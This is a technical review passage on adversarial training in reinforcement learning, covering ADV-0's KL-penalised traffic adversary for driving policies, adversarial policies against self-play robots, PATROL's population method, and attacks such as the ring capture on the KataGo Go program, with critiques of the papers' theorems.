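Let Y be a path for the adversary's vehicle, and let G_ref(Y) be the probability that a pretrained model of natural traffic gives to that path in a particular scene. If the defender π earns J(π, Y) against the path Y, the adversary looks for a distribution G over paths that minimises

E_G[J(π, Y)] + τ KL(G‖G_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far G is from G_ref. It is the average of ln(G/G_ref) over paths drawn from G, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The temperature τ sets the price of departing from natural traffic. The minimum has a known form, called a Gibbs distribution:

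G⋆(Y) = G_ref(Y) exp(−J(π, Y)/τ) / Z

Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The adversary therefore keeps the natural probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows as the defender's return falls. This made-up example shows the effect of the temperature:

| Other vehicle | Defender's return | Natural traffic | τ = 100 | τ = 10 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane | 50 | 90% | 87.8% | 42.6% | 0% |
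| Cuts in | 30 | 9% | 10.7% | 31.5% | 0% |
| Brakes hard in front | 10 | 1% | 1.5% | 25.9% | 100% |

A path with zero probability in the natural model keeps zero probability at every temperature. The remaining paths have no sharp cutoff, only a penalty that grows as a path becomes less likely under the natural model.

Such an adversary gives the defender a graded floor. Let W(π) be the minimum of the penalised expression, which works out as

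W(π) = −τ ln E_ref[exp(−J(π, Y)/τ)]

where the average is over natural traffic. Since W(π) is the minimum, the defender's return in any traffic G is at least W(π) − τ KL(G‖G_ref). In the example with τ = 10, W is 42.5, so traffic at a KL divergence of 0.27 from natural traffic leaves the defender with at least 39.8.

The formula for W is exponential utility, a standard way to express risk aversion, applied to the returns in natural traffic. It has no term for the adversary. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review, credits Osogami (2012) with showing this equivalence. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) connects penalised adversaries more generally with a family of risk measures that includes the KL case. A designer could in principle train a risk-averse defender in natural traffic and reach the same policy. The practical advantage of the adversary is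 that it makes hard braking more frequent in training. With τ = 10, the defender encounters it in about one episode in four instead of one in a hundred.

ADV-0 uses much lower temperatures, 0.05 to train the generator and 0.1 to pick paths, with returns typically around 40 or 50. At 0.05, any change that lowers the return by 1 benefits the adversary if it raises the KL divergence by less than 20. The penalty then excludes little besides paths that the natural model would almost never produce, so the exact Gibbs adversary is close to a worst-case one.

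### Training the generator from preferences

Computing Z would require the defender's return against every possible path. ADV-0 avoids this by teaching the generator from comparisons:

1. The generator proposes 32 candidate paths for a scene.
2. A proxy estimates the defender's return against each candidate. It lays the candidate over up to five of the defender's recent paths in that scene and checks for progress, collisions and departures from the road.
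3. The algorithm pairs candidates whose estimated returns differ by more than 5 and whose paths are more than 2 metres apart. In each pair, it prefers the path that leaves the defender with less.
4. The generator's weights change to make preferred paths more likely, relative to the natural model.

For a preferred path Y_w and a rejected path Y_l, the loss is

−ln σ(τ [ln(G(Y_w)/G_ref(Y_w)) − ln(G(Y_l)/G_ref(Y_l))])

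where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is direct preference optimisation, a method that researchers developed for language models. It suits the Gibbs adversary because Z cancels when two paths are compared. With τ = 10 in the table above, the logarithm of the probability ratio is 3.25 for hard braking and −0.75 for keeping the lane. The gap of 4, multiplied by τ, gives 40, which is exactly the difference in return.

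The paper's proof that this loss recovers the Gibbs distribution assumes random labels. If two returns differ by 0.5, for example, the label should favour the less damaging path 38% of the time. ADV-0 always prefers the path with the lower estimated return, so the loss keeps falling as the probability ratio grows and has no finite minimum. With the margin of 5, the two rules give almost identical labels, but the loss still has no finite minimum. The trained generator therefore probably stays near natural traffic more because of its small learning rate and limited training than because of the penalty.

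In the outer loop, the defender trains against the current generator with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. For each episode, the generator proposes 32 paths and ADV-0 picks one, favouring those with low estimated returns. After every five defender updates, ADV-0 trains the generator for one round.

Picking paths this way moves the traffic further from the natural model than the generator's own KL divergence indicates. If the 32 candidates were independent and had distinct scores, always picking the most damaging one would add a divergence of ln 32 − 31/32, or about 2.5, even if the generator had never changed.

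The researchers measured how well the proxy finds damaging paths by running all 32 candidates in the simulator for each of 20 held-out scenes, at four stages of training and with five seeds. The defender could react in these 12,800 runs, but it cannot react in the proxy's calculation.

| How the path was picked | Defender's return | Crashes | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.2 | 31% | 7% |
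| Collision score only | 34.6 | 57% | 8% |
| ADV-0's proxy | 29.9 | 51% | 21% |
| Lowest simulated return (oracle) | 27.6 | 54% | 23% |

The proxy achieves 85% of the oracle's reduction in return with a small fraction of the computation. The results also support using a zero-sum reward. Picking paths by collision score caused more crashes but left the defender with a higher return, because it missed most other failures, such as swerving off the intended route.

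The oracle is only the worst of 32 proposals, so 27.6 is still an optimistic estimate of the worst case. In a separate test on a policy trained on recordings, a hand-written attack that steers a vehicle into the defender's path reduced the return to 24.9, while ADV-0's trained generators left it at 39.1. Part of that difference arises because the generators are penalized for departing from natural traffic and the hand-written attack is not.

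### The convergence theorem

Theorem 3.1 states that, with exact inner optimisation and exact policy improvement, the idealised updates converge to a unique equilibrium of the penalised game. The proof uses a version of Shapley's operator that includes the penalty:

(TV)(s) = max_a min_G { r(s, a) + γ E_G[V(s′)] + τ KL(G‖G_ref) }

T is a contraction by much the same argument as Shapley's operator, so it has exactly one fixed point. The only new step is to show that the inner minimum, a soft minimum of the same form as W, cannot widen the gap between two guesses. This holds because adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the soft minimum, and raising any outcome never lowers it.

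That part of the proof is sound. The step from the operator to alternating training is weaker, because a contraction does not make every alternating scheme converge. The naive method, for example, can cycle in finite games. For this step the paper cites Tessler and colleagues, but their convergence theorem covers a different game, the one with randomly replaced actions.

The maximisation in ADV-0's outer loop also differs from the one in the operator. In the operator, the adversary responds separately to each action the defender might take, and the defender chooses the action with the best resulting value. The outer loop holds one adversary fixed and searches for the policy with the highest return against it.

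Suppose two cars meet at a junction, and the defender earns 10 if exactly one car goes and 0 if both go or both wait. In natural traffic the other car goes half the time, and τ is 5. Against a defender that always goes, the Gibbs adversary goes 88% of the time, so the defender earns 1.2 on average. The defender's best policy against that fixed adversary is to always wait, which earns 8.8. The next adversary waits 88% of the time, so the defender switches back to going, and the two repeat the matching pennies cycle even though each step is solved exactly.

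The operator's fixed point gives both actions a value of 2.83, but the equilibrium value of this game is 5. A defender that goes half the time earns 5 against any adversary, and no defender can guarantee more. The operator's value is lower because its adversary sees the defender's action before choosing, while ADV-0's adversary commits to a path before the episode starts. The fixed point is therefore an equilibrium of a different game, in which traffic reacts to every action. The paper's appendix uses a minimax theorem to justify swapping the order of the players, but that theorem applies when the defender can randomise, and the operator picks a single action.

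Two changes would bring the training closer to a provable method. The first is to follow Hoffman and Karp's order of steps in a game with reactive traffic, evaluating the defender against the full Gibbs response and then choosing new actions with the operator. The second is to take small defender steps against an accurate Gibbs adversary. The penalty makes the adversary's best response unique and lets it change smoothly with the defender's policy, so the slope of the return against that adversary is also the slope of W. At the junction, one gradient step of size 0.05 moves the defender from going 60% of the time to almost exactly 50%.

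In practice, ADV-0 takes partial steps for both players, so it doesn't necessarily cycle as the exact version does at the junction. But the theorem does not cover partial steps. Some of the six learning algorithms in the experiments also reuse episodes from earlier adversaries, so with those algorithms the defender trains against a mixture of old and new traffic.

The paper itself lists several differences between the theory and the implementation:

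- The defender's reward leaves out the KL term that appears in the operator.
- The adversary chooses among a finite set of candidates instead of all possible paths.
- The proxy replaces the true return.

The missing KL term probably matters least. When the adversary commits to its path distribution before the defender acts, the penalty is constant for the defender, so omitting it does not change the defender's best policy. The omission would matter in the theorem's game, where the penalty depends on the state and action. The finite set is a more serious restriction, because a damaging manoeuvre cannot affect training if it is missing from all 32 proposals.

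According to the paper, the proxy only has to rank candidates correctly, not estimate their returns accurately. In the 12,800 simulated runs, it ordered 80% of pairs correctly when their true returns differed by more than 5, and it identified the most damaging candidate 61% of the time. This is accurate enough to produce strong attacks, but it does not satisfy the assumption that the proxy preserves the ranking.

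### A lower bound that favours no adversary

Theorem 3.2 addresses what most designers care about, the return in real traffic:

J(π, real) ≥ J(π, adversarial) − [√2 γ V_max/(1 − γ)] √KL(G‖G_ref)

V_max is the maximum magnitude of the value function. All six learning algorithms use a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the penalty about 140 V_max √KL.

The paper reports a "KL drift" of 0.27 for ADV-0 after two million training steps, without defining the term. It also reports 0.11 for CAT and 0.18 for a version of ADV-0 whose generator never changes. The divergence in the theorem would be zero for an unchanged generator, so the drift may be a different quantity. If 0.27 is still about the right size, the penalty is 73 times V_max, and the bound excludes no outcome because no policy can earn less than −V_max. The divergence would have to be below about 0.0002 for the bound to exclude anything.

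The paper's companion theorem, a "worst-case safety certificate", has the same problem. It bounds the discounted total of safety violations in real traffic by the total in adversarial traffic plus a penalty of about 14,000 √KL. At a KL divergence of 0.27, the penalty is about 7,300, but the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative.

The bound on return is so loose partly because the proof counts the difference between the two kinds of traffic at every time step, as if the adversary drew a new path each time. ADV-0 draws only one path per episode. If the difference is counted once per episode, a standard inequality limits the gap in return to √(KL/2) times the range of possible episode returns, or 0.37 times the range for a divergence of 0.27. If returns lay between 0 and 60, the penalty would be 22, which is large, but the bound would no longer be vacuous.

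The theorem has a more basic weakness that a tighter penalty would not fix, which is that a designer who wanted the highest bound from it would train in ordinary simulated traffic. The proof assumes that the reference model reproduces real traffic, so the return in real traffic is J(π, G_ref), the return with no adversary. If the generator equals the reference model, the penalty is zero and the bound is exact. Any other generator gives a bound that is no higher, because the same inequality holds with the two kinds of traffic exchanged, so the return in adversarial traffic can exceed the return in natural traffic by at most the penalty.

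The paper concludes that training against the generated adversary improves a lower bound on real-world return. This is true while the generator is held fixed, because a higher return in adversarial traffic raises the bound by the same amount. But the adversary's updates are designed to lower that return and usually increase the divergence, and both changes reduce the bound.

Adversarial training is useful when real traffic contains more dangerous behaviour than the reference model predicts. The theorem has no term for that difference, but the floor W(π) − τ KL does if the KL divergence is taken from real traffic to the reference model. Raising W then raises a bound that applies to traffic outside the model's predictions. To use this bound, a designer would need to estimate how far real traffic departs from the model, and would need an adversary close enough to the Gibbs distribution to measure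 W.

### Crash rates in held-out scenes

The experiments test policies directly and do not rely on either theorem. The researchers trained defenders on 400 scenes with five methods, six learning algorithms and five random seeds. They then tested each policy on 100 held-out scenes, using the original recorded traffic and four types of attack. One of the attacks, SAGE, was not used to train any defender. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a crash, averaged over the six algorithms.

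| Training traffic | Recordings | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Hand-written attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 0.159 | 0.289 | 0.271 | 0.263 | 0.217 | 0.240 |
| ADV-0, fixed generator | 0.167 | 0.317 | 0.299 | 0.270 | 0.239 | 0.258 |
| CAT | 0.183 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.307 | 0.261 | 0.279 |
| Hand-written attacks | 0.201 | 0.331 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.279 | 0.287 |
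| Recordings only | 0.209 | 0.374 | 0.368 | 0.339 | 0.310 | 0.320 |

Training with ADV-0 reduced the average crash rate by a quarter compared with training on recordings, and by 14% compared with CAT. Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed least in every kind of traffic, including unmodified recordings, so training for robustness did not worsen ordinary performance here. These results are good evidence that the method helps against several existing attacks, but they do not show that the defender's worst-case return rose during training or that the two players approached an equilibrium.

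Most of the reduction in crashes came from picking damaging paths rather than from training the generator. With a fixed generator, the crash rate fell from 0.320 to 0.258. Training the generator with preference learning lowered it by a further 0.018, though this accounted for nearly half of the gain in return. More than half of that 0.018 came from TD3, a refinement of DDPG, whose crash rate fell from 0.314 to 0.255. The average reduction for the other five algorithms was about 0.010.

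The researchers also used TD3 to test whether the generator has to keep adapting. When they trained it once on preferences from the initial defender and then froze it, the final crash rate was 0.378, higher than the 0.344 from training on recordings. The frozen generator had specialised in the weaknesses of an untrained driver, so it was apparently of little use later in training. Because TD3 benefited most from preference learning, this comparison may exaggerate the advantage of continued adaptation for other algorithms.

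The five kinds of test traffic are only a sample of possible adversaries, and the "ADV-0 attacks" in the table come from the generator before preference learning. The paper also tests the defenders against trained generators, which is closer to a worst-case test. Against these generators, defenders trained with preference learning earned 43.5 instead of 44.6, and those trained against the fixed generator earned 39.0 instead of 41.0. A stricter test would freeze each final policy and train a new generator against it from scratch, as Pinto and colleagues did for robots.

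The strength of the hand-written attack is hard to estimate. It caused crashes in 70% of episodes when the researchers compared attacks on a PPO policy trained on recordings, but in only 38% against the same kind of policy when they compared training methods. The second comparison used each policy's best checkpoint, which may explain part of the gap. For the same reason, it does not show whether the last policy of a run performs well.

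Stability over longer training does not distinguish the methods either. None of ADV-0's five runs of two million steps diverged, and none of CAT's did. ADV-0 took 5.9 hours per million steps and CAT took 4.0, so CAT could have trained for almost 50% more steps in the same computing time.

Performance also depended on the temperature for picking paths, and the defender did worse when it was close to zero. The researchers suggest that an overly aggressive adversary overwhelms the defender early in training. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues), which shares several researchers with ADV-0, responds to this kind of problem by generating scenes that the defender can resolve and sampling them to suit its current ability. An adversary that chooses scenes to help the defender learn is no longer minimising the defender's return, so the zero-sum theorems would not apply to it.

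### Hard scenes from real recordings

Generated attacks may not resemble the dangers of real roads. The researchers therefore searched another 500 held-out recordings for scenes with a very short time to collision (7.4% of recordings), narrowly missed crossings (3.4%), harsh braking (3.2%) or unusual movements (5.2%). Each category contained between 16 and 37 scenes. The table shows averages over the four categories, with simulated traffic that reacts to the defender.

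| Training traffic | Near misses | Time needing emergency braking | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 63% | 34% | 0.99 s |
| CAT | 83% | 45% | 0.83 s |
| Hand-written attacks | 74% | 49% | 0.86 s |
| Recordings only | 90% | 70% | 0.59 s |

The second column is the share of time in which the car would have had to brake harder than 6 metres per second squared to avoid a collision. ADV-0 did best on all three measures. When the other vehicles followed their recorded paths without reacting, ADV-0 again had the lowest near-miss rate, at 61%, though the policy trained on hand-written attacks had a slightly longer time to collision.

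These results are the paper's best evidence about real danger, because no adversary generated the scenes. However, a near miss counts only if the episode has no collision, and the test results don't include crashes, so a policy could in principle improve its score by crashing. ADV-0's lower crash rates elsewhere make that an unlikely explanation for its better score. The scenes also come from the same dataset as the training scenes and the recordings behind the natural-traffic model, so the test covers rare events within that dataset but doesn't show how the policy would handle a new city or a different style of driving.

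The researchers also used ADV-0 to fine-tune two existing motion planners, which output a path for a separate controller to follow. The average crash rate fell from 0.357 to 0.263 for one and from 0.396 to 0.305 for the other. Both planners had previously learned only by imitating recorded drivers, and the comparison doesn't include planners fine-tuned by reinforcement learning in ordinary traffic. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice in the simulator rather than from the adversary.

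## Contests between two trained agents, from simulated robots to Go

In the robot and driving experiments, a designer invented the adversary and decided how much damage it could do. In a contest such as wrestling or Go, the opponent is part of the task, and the rules themselves make the game zero-sum if one player's win is always the other's loss. The designer also doesn't have to guess the threat set, because it contains every way of playing that the rules allow, including that of any opponent the defender meets in deployment. These contests are therefore the strongest case for expecting an equilibrium policy to have a guaranteed minimum payoff.

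Researchers usually train agents for contests by self-play, in which a policy plays against current or earlier versions of itself. In fictitious play, an idealised relative of self-play, the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium in finite zero-sum games. This gave some reason to hope that a policy trained through long self-play would be hard to exploit.

### Beating a frozen opponent

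In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this hope on pairs of simulated robots that another group had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. They froze one robot's policy and trained a new opponent against it with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the defender's training. The attacker could observe the defender's actions but not its network weights, and received a reward only at the end of each episode.

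In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner wins by reaching a line behind a blocker, and the blocker wins otherwise. The original blocker won 47% of episodes, while the new one won 86% without standing up. It fell into a contorted position, and the runner toppled over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the new blocker's wins.

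Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the observed position of the blocker's joints with a fixed, typical one.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Hiding the opponent from the runner makes it worse against a normal blocker but almost immune to the adversarial one. The adversary therefore wins by influencing what the runner observes. The results also show that these policies have no single ranking by strength, so a good record against ordinary opponents is little evidence of how a policy will perform in the worst case.

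The blocker gained 39 percentage points by changing only its own policy, so the self-play pair was not at equilibrium. The two players' exploitabilities add up to at least 39 points. Nobody has computed the value of the game, so the runner's share is unknown.

The attack was weaker in other contests. In sumo between humanoid robots, a player that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One defender fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the adversary won 62% and 45% of episodes, less than the best existing opponent, so PPO clearly missed a better response. The attack did worse still between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that those robots are harder to attack because the opponent controls only 15 of the numbers the defender observes, instead of 24.

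### Retraining against the last attacker

Gleave and colleagues tried two ways of retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker that had beaten it. When the runner trained only against this adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the original blocker. When it trained against a random mixture of the two blockers, the adversary again won about 10% of the time, and the original blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%.

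They then repeated the attack on each retrained runner. The new blockers won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining had made the runner much better against the blocker it trained with, but had not measurably improved its worst-case performance.

One would expect this outcome from the theory of finite games. Hoffman and Karp's improvement step prepares the defender for every action the adversary could take, whereas fine-tuning trains it toward a best response to one frozen attacker and does not limit its losses to other opponents.

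The second generation of blockers had to make physical contact, which is encouraging because it suggests that retraining removed the attacks that work by confusing the runner. If each round permanently removed one kind of attack, the process would eventually run out of attacks, as double oracle does in a finite game. But plain alternation keeps only the latest opponent, so an old weakness can return.

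*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses matching pennies, where best responses cycle endlessly, to show that iterated retraining may never converge. Its appendix reports ten rounds of iterated retraining in You Shall Not Pass, the table-tennis game Pong, the strategy game StarCraft II and a simple mathematical game, and the policies did not settle in any of them.

### PATROL's update

PATROL trains directly toward an equilibrium because an equilibrium policy has a guaranteed minimum payoff against any attacker. The guarantee requires an exact equilibrium, which training may not reach.

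The method keeps K pairs of policies, each with one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. Each iteration does the following for every pair:

1. Find the stored player-2 policy that does most damage to this pair's player 1, and the stored player-1 policy that does most damage to this pair's player 2.
2. Update each of the pair's two policies with PPO against the opponent found for it.
3. Re-estimate the pair's value function from new episodes.

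At the end, all the stored policies play each other, and the method returns the strongest one for each player.

The game xy, where the defender chooses x to raise the product and the adversary chooses y to lower it, shows why training against the most damaging opponent can help. Suppose there are two pairs, at x = y = 0.5 and x = y = −0.5. The most damaging opponent for x = 0.5 is y = −0.5, so a gradient step of size 0.1 moves x to 0.45. The other three values also shrink to 0.45 in magnitude, and repeated steps move all four straight toward the equilibrium at 0.

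With a single pair of agents, the strongest stored opponent is always the partner, so the update is the simultaneous gradient step that spirals outward. Two identical pairs behave the same way, so the benefit of a population comes from differences within it.

Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, had already published a nearly identical algorithm. They proved that it converges if the payoff is concave in the maximising player's parameters and convex in the minimising player's, and if a zero gap between the results against the chosen opponents implies a saddle point. They describe the theorem as a sanity check, because its assumptions "do not necessarily hold for neural networks".

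In experiments on grid-world soccer, the board game Gomoku and sumo between four-legged robots, the method learned faster than self-play, and larger populations generally did better. However, learning speed was measured in episodes per agent, and training six pairs takes about six times as many episodes in total as training one, plus the matches that select the opponents.

### What PATROL's theorem assumes

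Guo and colleagues make a much stronger claim. Their Theorem 2 states that the learned pair satisfies the saddle-point inequality to within ε, the error in the estimated values, even if the value function is neither convex nor concave. The statement and its proof rely on these assumptions:

- The players' rewards are bounded and exactly opposed, and the players move at the same time.
- The value function is smooth and differentiable.
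- Each value estimate uses enough episodes, and the value network can fit the estimates to within ε.
- The learning rate stays between a lower and an upper limit, both of which change from step to step.
- K is large enough that the strongest stored opponent is the strongest opponent that exists.

The required number of episodes is large but achievable. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, a standard inequality gives about 74,000 episodes to estimate the return of one pair of policies to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The learning rate is more of a problem, because its upper limit goes to zero as the gap between the results against the chosen opponents closes, and the proof does not show that some learning rate always satisfies the limits. The experiments use fixed learning rates.

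The proof depends mostly on the assumption of a "reasonable large" K, but the experiments use K = 2, and two stored policies will include a true best response only by luck. A gap of zero also does not show that training has succeeded, because the gap is zero whenever all the pairs are identical, even if they are not at an equilibrium.

A further assumption is hidden in the proof, which tries to show that every update brings the policies closer to the equilibrium. Let π be player 1's current policy, π⋆ its equilibrium policy, v the chosen opponent and g the gradient of the return. The proof needs the inequality

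g · (π − π⋆) ≤ V(π, v) − V(π⋆, v)

This is the inequality that defines a concave function, applied to π and π⋆. It means that the gradient points at least roughly towards any better policy. Guo and colleagues derive it from a condition on two successive policies in training, but that condition implies nothing about a distant π⋆. The proof also uses the matching convexity inequality for player 2. It therefore covers essentially only the convex-concave case, which Zhong and colleagues had already covered, and the claim about other value functions is unproven.

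The claim is also false in general. A game in which the adversary has no influence is still a zero-sum game, so the earlier two-choice problem with one shared weight is a valid test of the claim. In that problem, gradient training moves any weight that starts below about 0.41 away from the best policy, whatever the opponent. The final tournament would correct this only if some other pair had started above 0.41.

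In one of the paper's test games, PATROL converges to a local equilibrium that leaves player 2 with a low floor. Player 1 chooses x to lower x³ − 9x² − 2y²x³ and player 2 chooses y to raise it, both between −50 and 50. The paper lists x = 6, y = 0 as the equilibrium, where the value is −108. But if player 2 stays at y = 0, player 1 can lower the value to −147,500 by switching to x = −50. Choosing y = √0.5 instead would guarantee player 2 a value of at least −22,500.

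Even a complete proof would not give a convergence rate, because a distance that falls at every step can fall arbitrarily slowly. A general guarantee with a fast rate would also conflict with the hardness results for min-max optimisation. The theorem does not provide a certificate for a finished network either. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the lower bound varies from game to game and that they cannot guarantee any specific win rate. To check the lower bound for a particular network, a designer would still need the best response to it.

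The paper also gives a more intuitive argument that each update narrows the gap between the two players' results against their chosen opponents. This holds while those opponents stay fixed, but the gap can widen again when new ones are chosen at the next iteration. The argument therefore supports improvement against current opponents, not monotone improvement in the worst case.

### PATROL on simulated robots and StarCraft II

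The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Guo and colleagues compared PATROL with self-play on four MuJoCo contests, Pong and StarCraft II, with four training runs of each method. The table gives the share of games that player 1 won.

| Game | PATROL against PATROL | PATROL against self-play | Self-play against PATROL | Self-play against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 24% | 42% | 14% | 18% |
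| Kick and Defend | 56% | 85% | 44% | 45% |
| Sumo, four-legged | 50% | 54% | 41% | 42% |
| Pong | 51% | 52% | 47% | 50% |
| StarCraft II | 52% | 76% | 26% | 50% |

In every row, the PATROL policy is a stronger opponent than the self-play policy in the same role. In StarCraft II, player 1 can win 76% of games against self-play's player 2, and self-play's player 1 wins 26% against PATROL's player 2. The self-play pair's total exploitability is therefore at least 50 points, even though its two players are evenly matched against each other.

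The table leaves out humanoid sumo because the published win rates conflict. In games between PATROL's player 1 and PATROL's player 2, player 1 reportedly wins 49% and player 2 wins 72%.

Guo and colleagues also trained new attackers against the finished policies, using the PPO attack of Gleave and colleagues and a stronger one from 2021 that also rewards the attacker for making the defender act differently from usual. The attackers trained for 30 million steps in the MuJoCo games and about one million in StarCraft II. Both attacks won less often against PATROL's policies than against policies trained by self-play. The differences were statistically significant in every game except four-legged sumo, where attacks rarely succeed.

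On average, the attackers also won less often than the PATROL policy's own training partner. The paper treats this as confirmation of the floor. An equilibrium would produce this result, but so would a weak attack. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, PATROL's blocker beats PATROL's runner 76% of the time, so any attacker that wins less often than that has done worse than an existing policy. The same PPO attack did win more often than the self-play policies' original partners, so it was strong enough to find weaknesses in those policies. The comparison between methods is therefore good evidence, but the true worst case remains unknown.

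PATROL took 41.5 hours to converge on You Shall Not Pass, compared with 24 hours for self-play. Raising the number of policy pairs, K, from 1 to 2 increased the runner's win rate against a self-play blocker from 33% to 42%, while adding a third pair increased it only to 44%.

### Contests that are not zero-sum

Small choices in the reward can stop a contest from being zero-sum. Gleave and colleagues penalised their attackers for draws as well as losses. If both players are penalised for a draw, their rewards no longer sum to zero. Adding separate rewards for progress, which designers often do to speed up learning, has the same effect.

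In such a game, playing an equilibrium policy does not guarantee that the defender earns at least its equilibrium reward. Suppose the defender earns 2 and the opponent earns 1 when both play their equilibrium policies. The opponent could instead throw itself at the defender's legs, which would leave the defender with −5 and the opponent with 0. An opponent that maximizes its own reward will not do this, so the policies are still an equilibrium, but an attacker that only aims to hurt the defender will. The guarantee holds in a zero-sum game because the opponent maximizes its own reward by minimizing the defender's.

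The defender's worst-case return is still well defined, because it involves only the defender's reward. A designer can train or test against an attacker that receives the negative of that reward, which makes the game zero-sum again. The resulting policy may be too cautious against opponents that play to win.

*Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-Player Competitive Games* (2021), which shares three researchers with PATROL, introduced an attack designed for contests that are not exactly zero-sum. Guo and colleagues tested PATROL against this attack by adding intermediate rewards to You Shall Not Pass. The attack did less well against PATROL's policies than against policies trained by self-play. They see this empirical result as further support for their guarantee, but the theorem does not cover this game because its proof relies on one player's value being the negative of the other's.

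### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go avoids these complications because one player's win is the other's loss and the players can only place stones or pass. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses its moves by tree search, guided by a network that suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches for each move.

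Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an adversary that started from random weights. The adversary also used tree search, but on KataGo's turns the search took moves from KataGo's network instead of assuming that the opponent plays like the adversary. A random player loses every game against a strong opponent and learns little, so training began against early versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, training moved on to a stronger version and, later, to KataGo with more search.

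The first successful attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had trained on. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the same adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They ran the attack again, and after 2,223 processor-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, it produced a different strategy. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

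| KataGo version | Search per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | none | 100% | 1,048 |
| With the passing rule | 4,096 visits | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Original | 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| Original | 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on powerful consumer hardware. Search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence. The win rate from 50 games is a rough estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

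As with the masked runner, the results are not transitive, since the adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Other networks share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

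### Defences that the next attacker gets through

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began a mild form of adversarial training. They started 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the existing adversary had almost stopped working. It won none of 50 games against the new KataGo at 32 visits and 5.8% of 2,050 games at 11 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days against the improved networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% over 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% over 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, in a slightly different way. The defence had some lasting effect, because the attack now needed more computation for each point of win rate than it had against the original KataGo. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually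 make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computation. Making attacks harder benefits a designer, but it does not guarantee a minimum level of performance.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more systematically: adversarial training on hand-constructed positions, iterated adversarial training, and a change of network architecture. Some protected against already known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries.

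Most of the reliably effective attacks that these adversaries found were further versions of the ring attack. The defended programs seem to have learned to handle the examples they met without learning a rule that covers the rest. This differs from matching pennies, where iterated retraining fails because the defender has to abandon one good reply to adopt another, whereas a Go player can learn to protect rings of every kind at once. Tseng and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and identify gaps in the efficient generalisation of defences and the diversity of training.

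### What remains when the game is exact

Several explanations for fragile policies in earlier settings do not apply to Go. The training game is the real game, so there is no simulator error. The threat set contains every legal way of playing, and the rewards are exactly opposed. Because both players see the whole board and take turns, an optimal player never needs to randomise, so a network that always picks the same move in the same position could in principle play perfectly. An equilibrium exists, and a player who follows it is guaranteed at least the value of the game against any opponent.

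Three causes remain, and the experiments contain evidence of each. The first is limited coverage of states. Self-play seldom reaches the positions used in the ring attack, because neither copy of KataGo plays towards them. Starting a tiny share of games from such positions was enough to defeat the existing adversary. The gradient theorems for finite games also require coverage, but in a contest the opponent helps determine which states matter and can steer play towards those that were rare in training.

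Another cause is approximation error. The guarantees for approximate policy iteration depend on the largest value error in any state, so accuracy in ordinary positions cannot make up for a large error elsewhere. KataGo's estimate of a 99% chance of winning a lost position is close to the largest error possible. Tree search does not remove the problem, because it uses the same network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. Tseng and colleagues' result with a different architecture suggests that the problem is not specific to one network design.

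The last cause is the incomplete search for best responses. Self-play trains each policy against a near copy of itself, which has the same weaknesses and so is unlikely to learn to attack them. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Their own search was also incomplete, since it stopped at the passing trick and found the ring attack only after a rule blocked that trick. They suggest that population methods such as PSRO may be more robust than self-play but require more computation.

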